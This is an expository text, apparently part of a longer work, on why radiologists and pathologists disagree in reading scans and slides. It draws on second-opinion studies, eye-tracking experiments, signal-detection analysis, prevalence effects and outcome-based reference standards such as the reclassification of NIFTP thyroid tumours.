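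Disagreement is higher when radiologists read without knowing the first report, and higher again for complex scans. Brady cites a study of plain films from emergency departments in which two observers had major disagreements in 5 to 9% of cases. In another study, from Massachusetts General Hospital, three specialists blindly reinterpreted 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans, half of which they had originally reported themselves. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own. The samples were too small to show that radiologists contradict themselves more often than they contradict others, but the study gives no evidence that they agree with themselves more often.

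### Second opinions on tissue

When a patient moves to another hospital for treatment, that hospital's pathologists often re-read the original slides. *Mandatory second opinion surgical pathology at a large referral hospital* (1999) covers 21 months of such reviews at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. The reviewers changed 86 of 6,171 diagnoses (1.4%) in ways that greatly altered treatment or prognosis, not counting changes in a tumour's grade or stage. The rate was 9.5% for tissue from the linings of the chest and abdominal cavities, 5.1% for the female reproductive tract and 1.4% for the breast. In *Mandatory second opinion in cytopathology*, Lueck, Jensen and colleagues at the University of Iowa reported that reviewing slides of loose cells changed the patient's management in 1.2% of cases.

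According to California Healthline's *SECOND OPINIONS*, 23% of the changed diagnoses at Johns Hopkins (about 20 patients) went from malignant to benign and 5% (about 4) went from benign to malignant. The review undercounts missed cancers, so these figures don't show that pathologists wrongly diagnose cancer five times as often as they miss it. Most people travel to a large cancer hospital because a pathologist has told them they have cancer. Someone whose cancer a pathologist mistook for a harmless growth has no reason to go, so the hospital never reviews that slide.

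Selection therefore hides missed cancers. The Johns Hopkins rate is also low because patients referred for treatment mostly have established cancer, which the B-Path readers disagreed about far less than they did about atypia. The definition of a change matters at least as much. In *Breast Pathology Second Review Identifies Clinically Significant Discrepancies*, Khazai, Middleton and colleagues (2015) found such discrepancies in over 10% of patients at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, about seven times the Johns Hopkins rate for breast. Johns Hopkins left out changes of grade and stage, which can alter the treatment of breast cancer and probably account for part of the gap.

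In 2010, French pathologists began sending samples of every new or suspected lymphoma to Lymphopath, a network of specialists. Lymphomas are cancers of the immune system's white blood cells, and the classification then in use had more than 80 types. The specialists returned a diagnosis in eight days on average, in time to change the treatment. Laurent, Baron and colleagues (2017) analysed the first four years in *Impact of Expert Pathologic Review of Lymphoma Diagnosis*. Of 42,145 samples, they excluded skin samples and those that arrived without a proposed diagnosis, then compared the proposed diagnosis with the specialists' for the remaining 31,910.

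| | Formal diagnosis | Provisional diagnosis, sent for a second opinion | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 19,112 | 12,798 | 31,910 |
| Experts changed the diagnosis | 5.1% | 41.5% | 19.7% |
| Change likely to affect care | 3.7% | 37.8% | 17.4% |

The overall rate of 17.4% combines two kinds of cases. When the first pathologist was confident enough to sign a formal diagnosis, the experts made an important change in about 3.7% of cases. When the pathologist was unsure and asked for help, they did so in 37.8%. Earlier, smaller studies may have disagreed so much because they included different proportions of doubtful cases. Gaulard, one of the network's pathologists, put those studies' discordance rates at 6 to 28%.

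Many of the changes added detail to a diagnosis rather than correcting it. In 2,303 samples, the first pathologist had recognised a lymphoma without naming its type, and the experts supplied the type. Without these changes, the share of samples with an important change falls from 17.4% to 10.2%. Only 1.5% of samples changed between benign and malignant, in nearly equal numbers each way (255 from malignant to benign and 211 from benign to malignant). The balance differs from that at Johns Hopkins because French pathologists also sent samples they thought were probably benign. But they had no reason to send a lymphoma they did not suspect, so even this study undercounts misses.

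The experts also had unlimited access to special stains and genetic tests that many hospitals lacked, so some of the changes reflect extra information rather than a different reading of the same slide. A haematologist judged afterwards, using treatment guidelines, which changes would have affected care, so the 17.4% is an estimate, not a count of patients whose treatment changed. To check the experts, the network drew 319 cases at random and found that expert diagnoses agreed in 99% of them. Specialists agree much less often in blind tests. The extra tests leave less to judgement, but knowing the earlier diagnosis would also raise agreement.

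### Second opinions on scans

Cancer centres re-read scans too. In 1999, Gollub and colleagues reported that radiologists at a cancer centre had major disagreements with 17% of the original reports on body CT scans that patients had brought with them. In Britain that year, Loughrey and colleagues changed the cancer stage in 19% of the cases they reviewed. Both groups found that the most common mistakes concerned lymph nodes. Radiologists judge these largely by size, although infection can enlarge a node that has no cancer and a small node can contain cancer.

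The reviewing radiologist knows that the patient has cancer and usually has more clinical details, while the original radiologist may have been looking at a patient with vague symptoms. Often the reviewer can also see the first report, which turns the review into a double reading. The 17% therefore overstates how often a specialist would have done better than the original radiologist under equal conditions. Specialists also make mistakes. In Loughrey's study, a second specialist found a serious error in 4 of the 124 reviews by one of the first specialists, or about 3%.

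Knowing the diagnosis can change what a reader sees. Brady cites an experiment in which radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of women in whom mammography had since found a cancer too small to feel. They identified signs of cancer in 41% of the earlier films when reading blind and in 75% when they knew about the later findings. A reviewer who learns that the patient has cancer will therefore tend to find more to criticise in an old report than one who knows only that a colleague called the film normal.

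### Who has dense breasts

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing how often different readers reach a given conclusion in similar patients. Breast density suits this method because radiologists record it for almost every mammogram. Dense tissue can hide a tumour and raises the risk of cancer. In the mid-2010s about half of US states required clinics to tell women about their breast density, often with advice to discuss extra tests.

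In one American study, 83 radiologists at thirty facilities read 216,783 screening mammograms between 2011 and 2013. They rated breast density in four categories, the top two of which count as "dense". Overall, they rated 36.9% of the mammograms dense, but one radiologist did so for 6.3% and another for 84.5%. The middle half of the radiologists ranged from 28.9% to 50.9%, a spread of 22.0 percentage points. Adjusting for the women's age, race and body mass index narrowed that spread only to 20.9 points, so these differences between patients explain little of it.

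The researchers also followed women from one mammogram to the next, on average 1.2 years later. When a different radiologist read the second mammogram, the classification changed between dense and not dense for 17.2% of 34,271 women. When the same radiologist read both, it changed for 10.0% of 11,042 women. Kappa works out at 0.63 for different radiologists and 0.78 for the same one. The 10.0% includes real changes in the breast as well as the radiologist's own inconsistency. The difference of seven percentage points is a reasonable estimate of how much changing the radiologist adds to the rate of reclassification.

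The difference was only seven points, despite a range from 6% to 85%, because most women had their mammograms read by two radiologists who were nearer the middle. The study had no independent measurement of density, so it could not determine which radiologists were right.

Mammogram readings can be checked against later cancer diagnoses, and these checks also show wide differences among radiologists. In AHRQ's account of 24 community radiologists who read 8,734 screening mammograms, the younger, more recently trained radiologists had two to four times as many false positives as the older ones. OBG Management (2008) summarises a larger study of 123 radiologists and 35,895 mammograms of women with signs or symptoms of breast cancer. Sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100%, and false-positive rates from 0 to 16%. The radiologists read fewer than 300 of these mammograms each on average and saw few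 cancers, so chance widened the range of sensitivity. Sensitivity also varied among radiologists with similar false-positive rates, which suggests that they differed in skill as well as caution. But they had different patients, and some patients may have had cancers that were harder to see.

### Skill and caution in diagnosing pneumonia

Different readers sometimes get similar patients by chance, as they would in an experiment. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) used this to investigate why radiologists differ. The study covered chest X-rays taken from 1999 to 2015 in the emergency departments of US government hospitals for military veterans. After exclusions, it included 4,663,840 cases and 3,199 radiologists.

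In these departments, an X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call, so radiologists at the same hospital should see similar patients at similar times. Chan and colleagues checked this with 77 patient and X-ray order characteristics. These strongly predicted whether a patient was diagnosed with pneumonia, but barely predicted whether the patient's radiologist was one who diagnosed it often. The small imbalance almost disappeared in 44 of the 104 hospital groups, where the main result was stronger.

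The researchers then calculated a diagnosis rate and a miss rate for each radiologist. The diagnosis rate is the share of patients whose records show pneumonia around the time of the X-ray. The miss rate is the share of all patients who had no such diagnosis but received one within the next ten days. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would have raised the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would have raised the chance of a missed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%.

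Chan and colleagues found that patients whose radiologists diagnosed pneumonia more often were also more likely to go home with undiagnosed pneumonia. If radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in caution, the opposite would happen. A more cautious radiologist would diagnose everyone a less cautious colleague would, and some others as well, and so would miss fewer cases.

An invented pair of radiologists shows why skill must differ. Each reads the films of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia.

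| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 90 | 120 |
| Missed | 5 | 15 |
| Pneumonia correctly diagnosed | 45 | 35 |
| False alarms | 45 | 85 |

Reader B finds ten fewer cases of pneumonia than reader A and raises 40 more false alarms. A difference in threshold alone cannot explain this, because a stricter threshold would not make an equally skilled reader raise more false alarms. The comparison does not depend on the true number of pneumonias. If there were 70 instead of 50, B would still find ten fewer and raise 40 more false alarms. This helps because doctors often cannot tell whether a patient had pneumonia once the patient has taken antibiotics.

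The pattern shows that radiologists differ in skill, but not how much of the variation skill explains. To estimate that, the researchers built a model in which each patient has a hidden level of disease and the radiologist sees an imperfect signal of it. Skill is the correlation between the two, which averaged 0.85, with 0.76 at the 10th percentile and 0.93 at the 90th. Each radiologist sets a threshold for diagnosing pneumonia based on how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm. The average radiologist acted as though a miss was 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

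When the researchers used the model to simulate radiologists who all had average skill but kept their own preferences, variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and variation in miss rates fell by 78%. Giving them all the same preferences but leaving their skill unchanged reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on misses. The two reductions in diagnosis rate variation don't add up to 100% because skill and preferences interact. Radiologists who know they are less skilled have good reason to diagnose pneumonia more readily when a miss is so harmful.

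This changes what a hospital should do about radiologists who diagnose too much. Imposing one threshold on everybody would make the rates more uniform, but in the model it did slightly more harm than good because it increased misses while reducing false alarms. Improving skill reduced both. Pairing radiologists at random and combining their impressions closed 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis, which is modern support for Yerushalmy's double reading. The researchers call 35% an upper limit because two radiologists at the same hospital may be misled by the same things.

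The more skilled radiologists tended to be older, to read a higher proportion of chest films, and to write shorter reports but spend longer on them. Skill here includes more than eyesight and judgement. The emergency doctor makes the diagnosis together with the radiologist, so a radiologist who writes confusing reports will look less skilled. The study also counts missed cases only if the patient returns to a veterans' hospital, and some pneumonias develop after the X-ray. The researchers allowed for late pneumonias in the model, and they got similar results when they kept only patients who relied heavily on veterans' hospitals, or only pneumonias serious enough for admission. The exact percentages depend on the model's bell-curve assumptions, but the finding that skill differs holds without them as long as the assignment of patients was close to random.

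### The same radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

Radiologists may perform differently on a test set than in the clinic. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compared the two. Nine experienced radiologists re-read screening mammograms they had once read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. Both groups of films contained more difficult or abnormal cases than ordinary screening does. The study compared their decisions on whether to recall each woman for more tests with the decisions made in the clinic. On average, the radiologists did better in the clinic (P = 0.035) and differed less from one another (P < 0.01). Test sets may therefore exaggerate both how often readers are wrong and how much they vary.

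*Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening* reports that the Dutch screening programme adopted a target of recalling 2% of women after a laboratory study predicted that this would find 4.52 cancers per 1,000 screens. In 2011 the programme recalled 2.14% and found 6.3 per 1,000, 40% more than predicted. Its recent change from film to digital mammography may account for some of the difference, but the artificial conditions of the laboratory study are also a likely cause.

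In a larger American comparison, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017, *Correlation between screening mammography interpretive performance on a test set*) gave 83 radiologists one of four test sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them later read a fifth. For the same films, sensitivity was about the same in the test as in the clinic, but specificity was higher in the test (62 to 69%, against 47 to 62%). This seems to contradict the nine-radiologist study, but most of the original clinical readings came from other radiologists, and the result also depends on which films were chosen. These radiologists had an average specificity of 91% in their ordinary work, so the test sets must have contained many healthy women whom a clinic had recalled, and almost any second reader will clear some of those. Choosing films that the clinic got wrong makes its readings look less accurate, just as choosing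 cancers that it found makes them look more accurate.

Miglioretti and colleagues also compared radiologists' performance in the test with their performance in practice. For test sets with 15 cancers that were hard to see, the correlation was 0.46 for sensitivity and 0.24 for specificity, using an expert panel's recall decisions as the test's reference standard. For sets with 30 cancers, it was close to zero. Small numbers weaken such correlations, but they cannot explain why the correlations were lower for the sets with more cancers. The researchers concluded that a test reflects practice better when cancers are few and difficult, as they are in screening. If a hospital used a test with many obvious cancers to identify its weakest readers, its choices would be almost random.

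## Experiments on why readers disagree

Chan and colleagues showed that radiologists differ in skill as well as caution, but hospital records do not show what less skilled radiologists do differently. Researchers study this by tracking readers' eye movements, or by giving readers the same cases and changing one condition, such as how many of the cases show disease.

### Looking, recognising and deciding

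The eye sees fine detail only in a small area around the point of gaze, so a reader has to move their eyes to search an image. Llewellyn-Thomas and Lansdown recorded these movements in 1963, in the first such study of medical images. They found that each reader had their own search pattern and tended to cover the image unevenly, according to *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*.

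In 1978 Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody tracked radiologists' eyes as they looked for lung nodules on chest films, and sorted the errors by what the eyes had done. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives the definitions and the results:

| Type of error | Where the radiologist looked | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Never within 2.8 degrees of the nodule (about 3 cm on a film 60 cm away) | 30% |
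| Recognition | That close, but for less than 600 milliseconds | 25% |
| Decision | That close for more than 600 milliseconds | 45% |

In 70% of the errors, the radiologist had looked at the nodule. The split between recognition and decision errors is less certain because it depends on the time limit used to separate them. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, report that researchers use limits from 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the type of image. A longer limit would reclassify some decision errors as recognition errors. A reader who looked for a long time may also have been puzzled by the nodule, rather than having recognised and dismissed it.

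The mix of error types also changes with the type of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation* reports that decision errors are the most common type on chest films but made up a small share of errors in a study of chest CT, where ribs and vessels do not overlap the nodule. In virtual tours of the colon reconstructed from scans, radiologists made almost no search errors, and most of their mistakes were recognition errors.

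On CT, radiologists also have a large amount of lung to search. In an experiment reported by Diagnostic Imaging, they took an average of three minutes and 16 seconds and searched 26.7% of the lung tissue. The scans contained 157 nodules. Individual radiologists had between 86 and 143 of these within their field of gaze and detected between 47 and 114. One radiologist had 100 nodules in view and detected 47, while another had 124 in view and detected 103. If the first had also had 124 in view but still detected 47% of them, the total would have risen from 47 to 58. Detecting 83% of the original 100, the second radiologist's rate, would have raised it to 83. The difference between these two radiologists therefore came more from how often they detected the nodules in view than from how much lung they searched.

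Pathologists rarely overlook the important part of a breast biopsy slide. In *From Image to Diagnosis*, Brunyé, Balla and colleagues (2023) tracked the eye movements of 70 trainees and 20 experienced pathologists as they each read 14 digital slides. An expert panel had already marked the region of each slide that best showed its diagnosis. The readers drew a box around the region they thought most important, described it in writing and chose a diagnosis.

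| Step | Share of 1,075 readings |
|---|---|
| Looked at the panel's region | 94% |
| Drew a box that overlapped it | 68% |
| Described the contents of their own box correctly | 64% |
| Matched the panel's diagnosis | 44% |

The 94% figure is generous because a single pause of more than 80 milliseconds counted as looking. The figure for diagnosis is low partly because eight of the 14 slides showed atypia or low-grade DCIS. Readers matched the panel 61% of the time when they described the tissue correctly and 13% of the time when they described it wrongly. Whether their box overlapped the panel's region made little difference. Trainees gave a wrong description in 41% of readings and experienced pathologists in 21%.

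Brunyé and colleagues conclude that trainees should practise recognising and naming features. That seems sensible, but the link between description and diagnosis may be partly circular. A pathologist who describes the cells as atypical has already made most of the diagnosis, so one misjudgement would make both the description and the diagnosis wrong.

Tiredness could also make a radiologist's evening reading differ from the morning one. Waite and colleagues cite a study in which residents found lung nodules on CT less accurately after a day of reading, but experienced radiologists' accuracy did not decline. In another study they cite, radiologists who had worked overnight missed more fractures, raised more false alarms and took longer to look at the fractures.

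### Equal ability, different thresholds

Readers who notice the same things can still disagree about whether to report them. In an invented example, two radiologists read 100 films, 50 of which show disease, and rate each from 1 (clearly normal) to 5 (clearly abnormal). Their ratings match on every film, so they are equally good at telling diseased films from healthy ones. The strict radiologist reports only films rated 4 or 5, and the lenient one also reports films rated 3.

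| Rating | Films with disease | Healthy films | Strict radiologist | Lenient radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1 | Positive | Positive |
| 4 | 14 | 5 | Positive | Positive |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | Negative | Positive |
| 2 | 4 | 15 | Negative | Negative |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | Negative | Negative |

The strict radiologist catches 34 of the 50 diseased films (68%) and wrongly reports 6 of the 50 healthy ones (12%). The lenient radiologist catches 43 (86%) and wrongly reports 15 (30%). Each classifies 78 of the 100 films correctly. They would agree on all 100 if they used the same threshold, but only the lenient one reports the 18 films rated 3, so their agreement is 82% and their kappa is 0.65. A third radiologist who gave the same ratings but reported only films rated 5 would disagree with the lenient one on 37 films.

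A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve separates a reader's ability from the threshold the reader uses. The ratings above give four points on the curve, listed here as sensitivity and false-positive rate: 40% and 2%, 68% and 12%, 86% and 30%, and 94% and 60%. The strict and lenient radiologists are at different points on the same curve, and the area under it is 0.85. A better reader would have a higher curve, finding more cancers at every false-positive rate.

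Researchers who have only one point on the curve can estimate ability and threshold separately, using two formulas given by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*:

ability (d′) = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

threshold (criterion) = −[z(sensitivity) + z(false-positive rate)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The strict and lenient radiologists have nearly the same d′, 1.64 and 1.60. Their criteria are 0.35 and −0.28, where a higher number means more reluctance to report.

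The better threshold depends on how common the disease is. If the two radiologists screened 10,000 women, 100 of whom had cancer, the lenient one would find 18 more cancers than the strict one but raise 2,970 false alarms instead of 1,188. A reader who wants to make few mistakes should be stricter when the disease is rare.

### When cancers are rare

Radiologists may do this without intending to. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a Boston hospital's screening service. They spread them over nine months, so cancers still made up only about 1% of the films the service read. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted film as unusual. Nine months after the last film was inserted, six of the 14 read all 100, half of which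 showed cancer, in a single session of about three hours.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. False positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

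A change of threshold does not fully account for these figures. By the formulas above, the criterion fell from 0.16 in the clinic to −0.28 in the session, but d′ also rose, from 1.37 to 1.79. If only the threshold had changed, finding 88% of the cancers would have meant a false-positive rate of about 42%, not 27%. Evans and colleagues note from earlier experiments that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare, which may explain some of the extra misses in the clinic. The settings also differed in more than the proportion of cancers, since the session was obviously a test and only six of the 14 radiologists took part. Evans and colleagues could not have tested both proportions in the same setting, because radiologists in a clinic would notice at once if half the films showed cancer, and a laboratory test with 1% cancers would need thousands of normal films.

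David Gur's group had found no such effect in 2003. Fourteen readers looked for lung nodules, interstitial disease and collapsed lungs in sets of cases with five different rates of disease. The area under the ROC curve did not detectably change with the rate. But the area measures ability and does not depend on the threshold, so a reader could become much stricter without changing it. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, therefore reanalysed the readers' confidence ratings. As disease became rarer, the readers' confidence that it was present rose by about the same amount for diseased and healthy cases. Their threshold had therefore moved in the opposite direction from that in the Boston clinic.

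The experiment by Lyu and colleagues offers a likely explanation. They showed pictures of single white blood cells to 25 novices and 21 people who examine blood smears at work, most of them laboratory technologists. Participants judged whether each cell was a blast, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia, without being told how common blasts were. The share of blasts fell from 50% to 20% partway through, and in one half of the experiment participants learned after every picture whether they were right.

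With this feedback, both groups became stricter when blasts became rare, though the professionals' thresholds moved less. Without feedback, neither group changed its threshold significantly. People adjust to rarity only if they know about it. A radiologist in a screening clinic knows from experience that cancer is rare, but Gur's readers were in a laboratory and probably expected plenty of disease. In other experiments without feedback, people widened their definition of a target as it became rarer, for example by calling more purplish dots blue. This matches the rise in the readers' confidence.

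Direct tests of whether expectation affects readings have given mixed results. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest films, half of them abnormal, but led three groups to expect different numbers of abnormal films. Health Imaging's *Radiology* reports that they found no evidence of an effect on interpretative skill. The radiologists' threshold for calling a film abnormal could still have changed.

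In test sets, an unrealistic number of cancers therefore affects the area under the curve less than it affects the rates of misses and false alarms. But *The "laboratory" effect* found that radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory, the reverse of the Boston result, so no single correction can convert rates from one setting to the other.

### Clinical history and earlier images

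A reader learns from a patient's history how likely disease is and where to look for it. In *Increasing prevalence expectation in thoracic radiology leads to overcall*, three groups of radiologists read the same chest films after receiving different information about how common disease was. According to Lyu and colleagues' summary, expecting more disease did not significantly change sensitivity but lowered specificity, meaning that radiologists called more normal films abnormal. A worrying history could have the same effect.

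Clinical history can also help readers. Burti and colleagues cite a study of dogs' chest films in which relevant clinical information significantly improved accuracy. Whether history helps probably depends on what it contains. "Suspected cancer" only makes a reader more suspicious of everything, while "pain in the left side after a fall" directs attention to particular ribs. In either case, two readers who know different things about a patient have a reason to disagree even if they see the image equally well.

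Evidence about earlier images comes mostly from reviews of mistakes. Kim and Mansfield examined 656 radiological examinations in which an error had delayed the diagnosis. Waite and colleagues report that in 42% of these, the radiologist had missed the finding for no identifiable reason. In another 42%, the reviewers could suggest a cause, such as a misleading history, failure to consult earlier images, too much trust in an earlier report, or ending the search after finding one abnormality. The reviewers chose these causes after the event, so the list is useful for designing experiments but does not measure how much each cause contributes.

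### Tissue, stain and screen

A pathologist sees only a few thin slices of a biopsy, and the choice of slice can change the diagnosis. Low-grade DCIS and atypical ductal hyperplasia can differ only in whether the abnormal area reaches 2 mm. A round area 2.4 mm across appears that wide only in a slice through its centre. If the laboratory cut it at a random depth, it would appear less than 2 mm wide about 45% of the time. This is a rough guide because real lesions follow branching ducts, but two careful pathologists could reach different diagnoses from neighbouring slices.

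Staining varies as well. Thicker slices and longer staining make nuclei look darker, and dark nuclei look more abnormal. Staining affects HER2 scores most directly because they depend on the strength of the colour, so a pathologist could score the same tumour differently if two laboratories stained it. B-Path excluded both sources of variation, because one laboratory prepared the slides and all the pathologists reading a case saw the same slide. Its figures therefore miss some disagreement that occurs in practice, although its pathologists also lacked the extra slides that would settle some doubts.

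Reading slides on a screen instead of through a microscope seems to matter much less. In the Roche trial, pathologists were almost exactly as accurate either way, although the trial tested one manufacturer's system and individual diagnoses still changed.

Readers still disagree when all these sources of variation are removed. In Lyu's experiment, each picture showed one white blood cell near the centre, photographed by an automated instrument, so an expert had nothing to search for and no choice of tissue, stain or slice. Three specialists in blood pathology classified 748 of these pictures as blast or not, and all three agreed on 547 (73%).

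### Definitions that leave the boundary open

Written criteria describe typical cases in a category better than borderline ones. Ghofrani's drawing of a partly filled duct showed that pathologists can disagree about a rule even when no tissue is involved. The eye-tracking study of breast slides allows an estimate of how much of this disagreement remains with real tissue. In 463 readings, the pathologist or trainee looked at the panel's region, drew a box that overlapped it and described the box correctly. In 164 of these (35%), they still chose a different diagnosis from the panel, putting the boundary between categories in a different place.

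Training can cause such differences. MLO's *The current and ideal state of anatomic pathology patient safety* says pathologists learn different "mental maps" linking patterns to diseases because different experts taught them. Two pathologists can therefore each apply their own teachers' rules consistently and still disagree for their whole careers. More experience would not correct this unless one of them learned the patients' outcomes.

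### What reduces disagreement

An intervention can increase agreement without increasing accuracy. If the lenient radiologist in the example above adopted the strict one's threshold, their agreement would rise from 82% to 100%, but each would still read 78 films correctly. Studies of training or new criteria therefore need to measure both, but many measure only agreement.

Shared criteria are the most common remedy for disagreement. Schnitt's experts, who used them, agreed far more often than Rosai's, who did not, though the two groups read different lesions. The College of American Pathologists' guideline *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026) recommends standard criteria, sets of calibration slides and conferences where colleagues discuss difficult cases. It makes strong recommendations, based on evidence of moderate certainty, for reviewing cases and doing so promptly, but its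 advice on improving agreement is a "good practice statement", which has no such rating.

Discussion can have a large effect on agreement. The two breast pathologists who scored the written descriptions in Brunyé's study agreed on 67.8% of 1,211 descriptions when they worked separately. They then saw each other's scores for the 390 on which they differed and discussed them, and agreement rose to 94.2%. Much of the original disagreement was about what an unusual phrase meant, which discussion can clear up. But the study had no independent way to check their scores, and one pathologist was senior, so some of the 26-point gain may have come from the junior pathologist deferring to the senior one.

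Telling readers whether their answers were right can change their thresholds more than their ability. In Lyu's experiment, novices were right 68.6% of the time with feedback and 66.8% without it, and professionals were right 80.1% and 79.3% of the time. Feedback did not improve ability, measured by d′, in either group. The experiment took an hour or less, so it is weak evidence about the effects of months of training. Studies of longer programmes sometimes measure confidence, which can rise without readers agreeing more or being right more often. *The learning curve in bladder MRI using VI-RADS assessment score* reports that three readers' average confidence rose from 3.31 to 4.21 on a five-point scale as they worked through successive batches of cases.

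Teaching people how to search has also produced mixed results. Waite and colleagues describe a study in which students learned to inspect chest films in a fixed order. They looked at more of each film than untrained students but interpreted the films no better, as one would expect if most misses happen after the eye reaches the lesion. But physician assistants who learned specific eye movements for chest films got better at identifying nodules.

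Some researchers have tried to counteract the effect of rarity by adding false cases so that readers see targets more often. In a simulated screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that participants then detected more targets. In the second of its two experiments, however, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, because the added cases made participants more lenient but no better at telling targets from other images. A clinic could get the same result by asking its radiologists to recall more women.

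Extra stains and genetic tests give the reader new information, so they can improve accuracy as well as agreement. They probably explain part of the near-perfect agreement among the French lymphoma network's specialists. But readers also have to interpret the stains, and the Yale pathologists often disagreed about HER2 slides with little or no staining. Extra tests are likely to help most when they give a clear yes or no, and least when they replace one graded judgement with another.

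Merging categories raises agreement most reliably. The College advises pathologists who grade inconsistently to use published systems, often with fewer grades, whose boundaries matter for treatment. In B-Path, 75% of the readings matched the panel when there were four categories. With no change in what any pathologist sees, merging atypia with DCIS would raise the figure to 83%, and merging atypia with the benign category would raise it to 89%. The second merger gains more because pathologists most often disagreed with the panel over whether a biopsy was benign or atypical. But it would also group women who have a raised risk of cancer with women who don't, so their doctors would no longer know which of them to watch.

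## Using patient outcomes to judge between readers

If a hospital merges atypia with a neighbouring category, its pathologists will agree more often, but their agreement cannot show which merger is better for patients. Adding more readers cannot show this either, and Elmore's team had no evidence that its expert panel predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants did. To find out which reader was right, investigators need evidence other than more readings.

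### Choosing an umpire

Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, proposed a way to compare a new test with an established one when neither is always right. They advise using a "fair umpire" to settle the cases on which the two tests disagree. The umpire need not be perfect, but it has to distinguish diseased patients from healthy ones to some degree, and it must not be biased towards either test. It could be the patient's later course, the response to treatment, exposure to a known cause of the disease, or another test.

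The same method works for two readers. Suppose they read 1,000 scans and disagree on 100, with reader A alone calling 50 diseased and reader B alone calling the other 50 diseased. Of these patients, 30 of A's 50 have the disease and 10 of B's 50 do. An umpire that detects 80% of disease and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people will flag 26 of A's patients (24 + 2) and 12 of B's (8 + 4). The umpire's mistakes shrink the gap from 20 patients to 14, but A still appears more accurate. The order could reverse if the umpire made mistakes at different rates in the two groups, for example because doctors biopsied only the patients whom B called diseased.

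Most of the available evidence has some weakness of this kind.

| Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Cancer that appears later | It may have started after the reading, and a lesion that a surgeon removed cannot appear later |
| Tissue from a biopsy or operation | It exists only for patients who seemed suspicious to somebody, and a pathologist has to interpret it |
| Molecular test | Harmless growths can carry mutations too |
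| Recurrence after treatment | It depends on the treatment and on each hospital's definition of recurrence |
| Death from the disease | It takes years, is rare in mild disease and relies on the recorded cause |
| Symptoms | They have many causes besides the abnormality on the image |

Disease can stay hidden in patients who don't have a biopsy. Suppose a radiologist calls 70 of 100 cancers positive, doctors biopsy only the women with positive films, and 10 of the 30 missed cancers surface before the study ends. The investigators know of 80 cancers, so they calculate a sensitivity of 88% instead of 70%. Longer follow-up uncovers more of the missed cancers, but it also adds cancers that developed after the reading. The same trade-off applies to screening trials that count later cancers.

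Treatment can make a correct reading look wrong. If a pathologist gives a dangerous tumour a high grade and treatment then cures the patient, the good outcome makes the grade look like overinterpretation.

Some lesions also have every feature pathologists use to define cancer but would never have caused symptoms or death. Detecting such a lesion is overdiagnosis. A reader who correctly identifies one as cancer from the tissue would be judged wrong by the patient's outcome. Doctors treat nearly everyone diagnosed with cancer, so they can seldom tell whose cancer was harmless.

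### A thyroid tumour that lost the name of cancer

Outcomes did settle one disputed boundary, in the thyroid gland. According to *Non‐Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm With Papillary‐Like Nuclear Features (NIFTPs)*, in 1977 Juan Rosai, who later tested the five breast experts, and a colleague studied six thyroid tumours that grew as small round follicles and concluded that they behaved like papillary carcinoma, a common thyroid cancer. Pathologists then came to diagnose papillary carcinoma mainly from the look of the cell nuclei, whether or not the tumour was invasive.

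Pathologists often disagreed about whether a tumour had the nuclei typical of papillary thyroid carcinoma. Even so, one encapsulated variant came to make up 10 to 20% of thyroid cancers in Europe and North America, and most patients received the usual treatment for thyroid cancer. In *Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma*, Nikiforov, Seethala and colleagues (2016) examined whether the noninvasive tumours warranted that treatment. Twenty-four thyroid pathologists from seven countries independently reviewed slides from 13 hospitals without knowing the patients' outcomes. They then agreed on diagnostic criteria, excluded cases that did not meet them, and looked at the follow-up.

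| | Tumours without invasion | Tumours with invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 109 | 101 |
| Median follow-up | 13 years | 3.5 years |
| Surgeon removed only one lobe of the thyroid | 67 | 15 |
| Received radioactive iodine | 0 | 85 |
| Recurrence or other adverse event | 0 | 12 |
| Died of the disease | 0 | 2 |

The patients with invasive tumours did worse despite heavier treatment and a much shorter follow-up. The group therefore renamed the non-invasive tumour "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features" (NIFTP), dropping the word "carcinoma".

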